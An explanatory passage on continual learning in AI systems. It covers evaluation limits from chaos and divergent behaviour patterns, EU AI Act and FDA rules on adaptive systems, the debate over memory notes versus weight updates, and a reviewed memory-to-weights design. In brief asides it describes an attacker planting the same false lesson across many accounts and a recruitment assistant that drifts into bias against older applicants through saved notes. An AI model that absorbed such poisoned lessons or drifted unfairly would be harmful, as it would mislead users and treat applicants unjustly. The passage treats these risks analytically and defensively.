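They identify two obstacles. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially:

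$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}, \qquad T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Here δ₀ is the initial difference between two systems, λ is its growth rate, and T is the time until the difference reaches a size Δ that makes prediction useless. If the difference doubles every session, it grows from 0.1% to 10% in about 6.6 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends this only to about 10 sessions.

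The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, and where it starts determines which one it settles into. An assistant that approves its first few refund requests may later retrieve those approvals and approve more, while one that starts with refusals becomes strict. If every sandbox run starts with refusals, the evaluators will see only the strict assistant. No number of runs can prove that they have found every pattern, though a single run can be enough to reveal a new one.

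Pacchiardi and colleagues call both obstacles plausible for current systems and leave the question of how common they are to experiments. They have not built the sandboxes or monitors they propose. They also recommend making systems easier to predict, for instance with update rules that shrink differences over time, or with circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when predictions become unreliable. Shrinking differences limits personalisation, however, because a system that always returns to the same behaviour can't learn much that is specific to one user.

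### How the law treats systems that keep learning

High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act include those for recruitment, credit decisions and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, such a system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". If the system continues to learn after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

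The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Neither text mentions weights, so the same rule could plausibly cover a system that adapts through notes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) supports this broad reading and suggests that revised system prompts and new data sources, as well as fine-tuning, might affect compliance. It also stresses that learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A recruitment assistant that saved the remark "managers prefer recent graduates" could start treating older applicants unfairly without any change to its weights.

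Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, left this rule unchanged. But the amendments postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A general-purpose assistant that reads invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk. Schnurr points out that such assistants generally have no initial conformity assessment, so regulators have no baseline for judging later changes.

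The US Food and Drug Administration handles medical devices in a similar way, through predetermined change control plans. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may need one.

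Both arrangements suit changes that a company can describe beforehand. A company can easily describe a plan to retrain a model each year on new patients, with a minimum accuracy it must reach. It is harder to describe the notes that an assistant might take over a year, although the company could specify which subjects the notes may cover and how far the assistant's behaviour may shift. The law may therefore favour scheduled weight updates over open-ended memory, even though notes are easier to read than weights.

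An approved change to one system can still cause problems in another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to trigger alarms on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm system hasn't changed and was validated with the old ratings, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse.

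### Whether context and memory are enough

HunterJay argues that long contexts, short notes and detailed documentation can do most of what people want from continual learning. After each task, the model writes a few notes that it will always see and longer documentation that it can look up. The time until the notes fill the available space is

$$T=\frac{C-W}{n\,m}$$

where C is the size of the context, W is the space a task needs, n is the number of tasks per day and m is the length of the notes from each task. With a context of 1 million tokens, 500,000 reserved for the task, and ten tasks a day that each add 1,000 tokens, the notes fit for 50 days. By then, HunterJay expects, the developer will have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and compress them. If the model adds only 1,000 tokens a day in total, there is room for 500 days.

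HunterJay thinks current models are not very good at writing and using notes yet, and that training can fix this. Training would score a model on how well its notes help later copies of it. Most of the copies' tasks would be similar, but about 10% would be unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. HunterJay hasn't tested the method.

Notes are also cheaper than separate weights for each user. Knoche explains that companies keep the cost of running models down by processing many users' requests together with the same weights, which is much harder if each user has a different version. Every version would also need retraining whenever a new model came out.

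*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who sets a much higher standard. He asks whether an AI could, with no human input, invent new fields and then further fields that build on them, as humanity has done since 30,000 BC. Byrnes doubts that language models can do this at all. If they can, he argues, they will need weight updates, because the context would otherwise have to contain "centuries of knowledge, entire new fields and ways of thinking" that were absent from training.

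The two positions are largely compatible. HunterJay mainly considers what an agent must know to work for a particular company, and relies on new models for gains in intelligence. Training those models still updates weights every few months, before release. Byrnes considers a system that must keep going without weight updates. Cases in between, such as an agent that spends a year on one difficult problem in cancer research, are harder to settle.

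In one experiment that Knoche describes, a model had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost much of the first language when it moved on to the second. A version that also updated some of its weights at several different speeds as it read did almost as well as when it had only one language to learn. This is evidence for using weight updates when there is a lot of unfamiliar material to learn. But the models in this line of work had at most about 8 billion weights, and the experiment didn't test the obvious alternative of keeping each language in a separate file and loading only the one needed.

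Frozen models made modest gains in Continual Learning Bench, which gives HunterJay's side some support on more ordinary work. However, the benchmark did not compare these gains with those from weight updates.

According to the sequence, if agents with unbounded weight updates turn out to be much more useful, open-source developers will probably release them, and competition will put pressure on commercial developers to do the same. Companies might instead give the public tested snapshots of these agents, which are safer, and use the riskier versions that keep updating for internal research.

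### Fast learning in memory, slow transfer to weights

A mixed design would use memory for immediate lessons and occasionally move some of them into the weights. Dorovatas and colleagues describe such a system. While working on a task, it keeps that task in a working memory, retrieves past experience from a long-term memory and adds new records. Once it has accumulated enough experience, it goes through those records while idle and trains the core model on what is useful. They compare this to the human brain, where the hippocampus stores events quickly and the cortex learns more slowly, partly during sleep.

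Their aim is to make agents more capable. To make the transfer safer as well, a developer could add a review:

1. Select lessons that many users' notes support, and remove private or local details.
2. Have people or other models check the selected lessons and the training examples based on them.
3. Train a copy of the model and keep the old version.
4. Test the copy on both the new lessons and the old safety tests, then release it with a version number.

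The day-first rule would fail the first step and stay a note. But thousands of similar corrections might support a general lesson that would help everyone, such as checking where a supplier is based before reading an ambiguous date.

This design keeps the speed of memory and gives weight updates the testing that personal notes lack. It would also suit a change plan that a regulator approves in advance. Its weak point is the transfer into the weights, which turns individual notes that people can read into shared changes that they can't interpret. Reviewers can read every training example and still fail to predict what the model will learn, as happened with the models that learned good behaviour in one setting and misapplied it in another. An attacker could also plant the same false lesson in many accounts to make it appear widely supported.

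Waiting longer between transfers gives the developer more time to test, but it also lets more untested memories accumulate. The new model also has to work with notes the old one wrote. If the old model underestimated delivery times and users' notes include an instruction to add two days, a new model that has learned to estimate correctly will give dates that are two days too late. The developer therefore has to test the new weights together with existing memories, and mark or rewrite the notes the update has made unnecessary.
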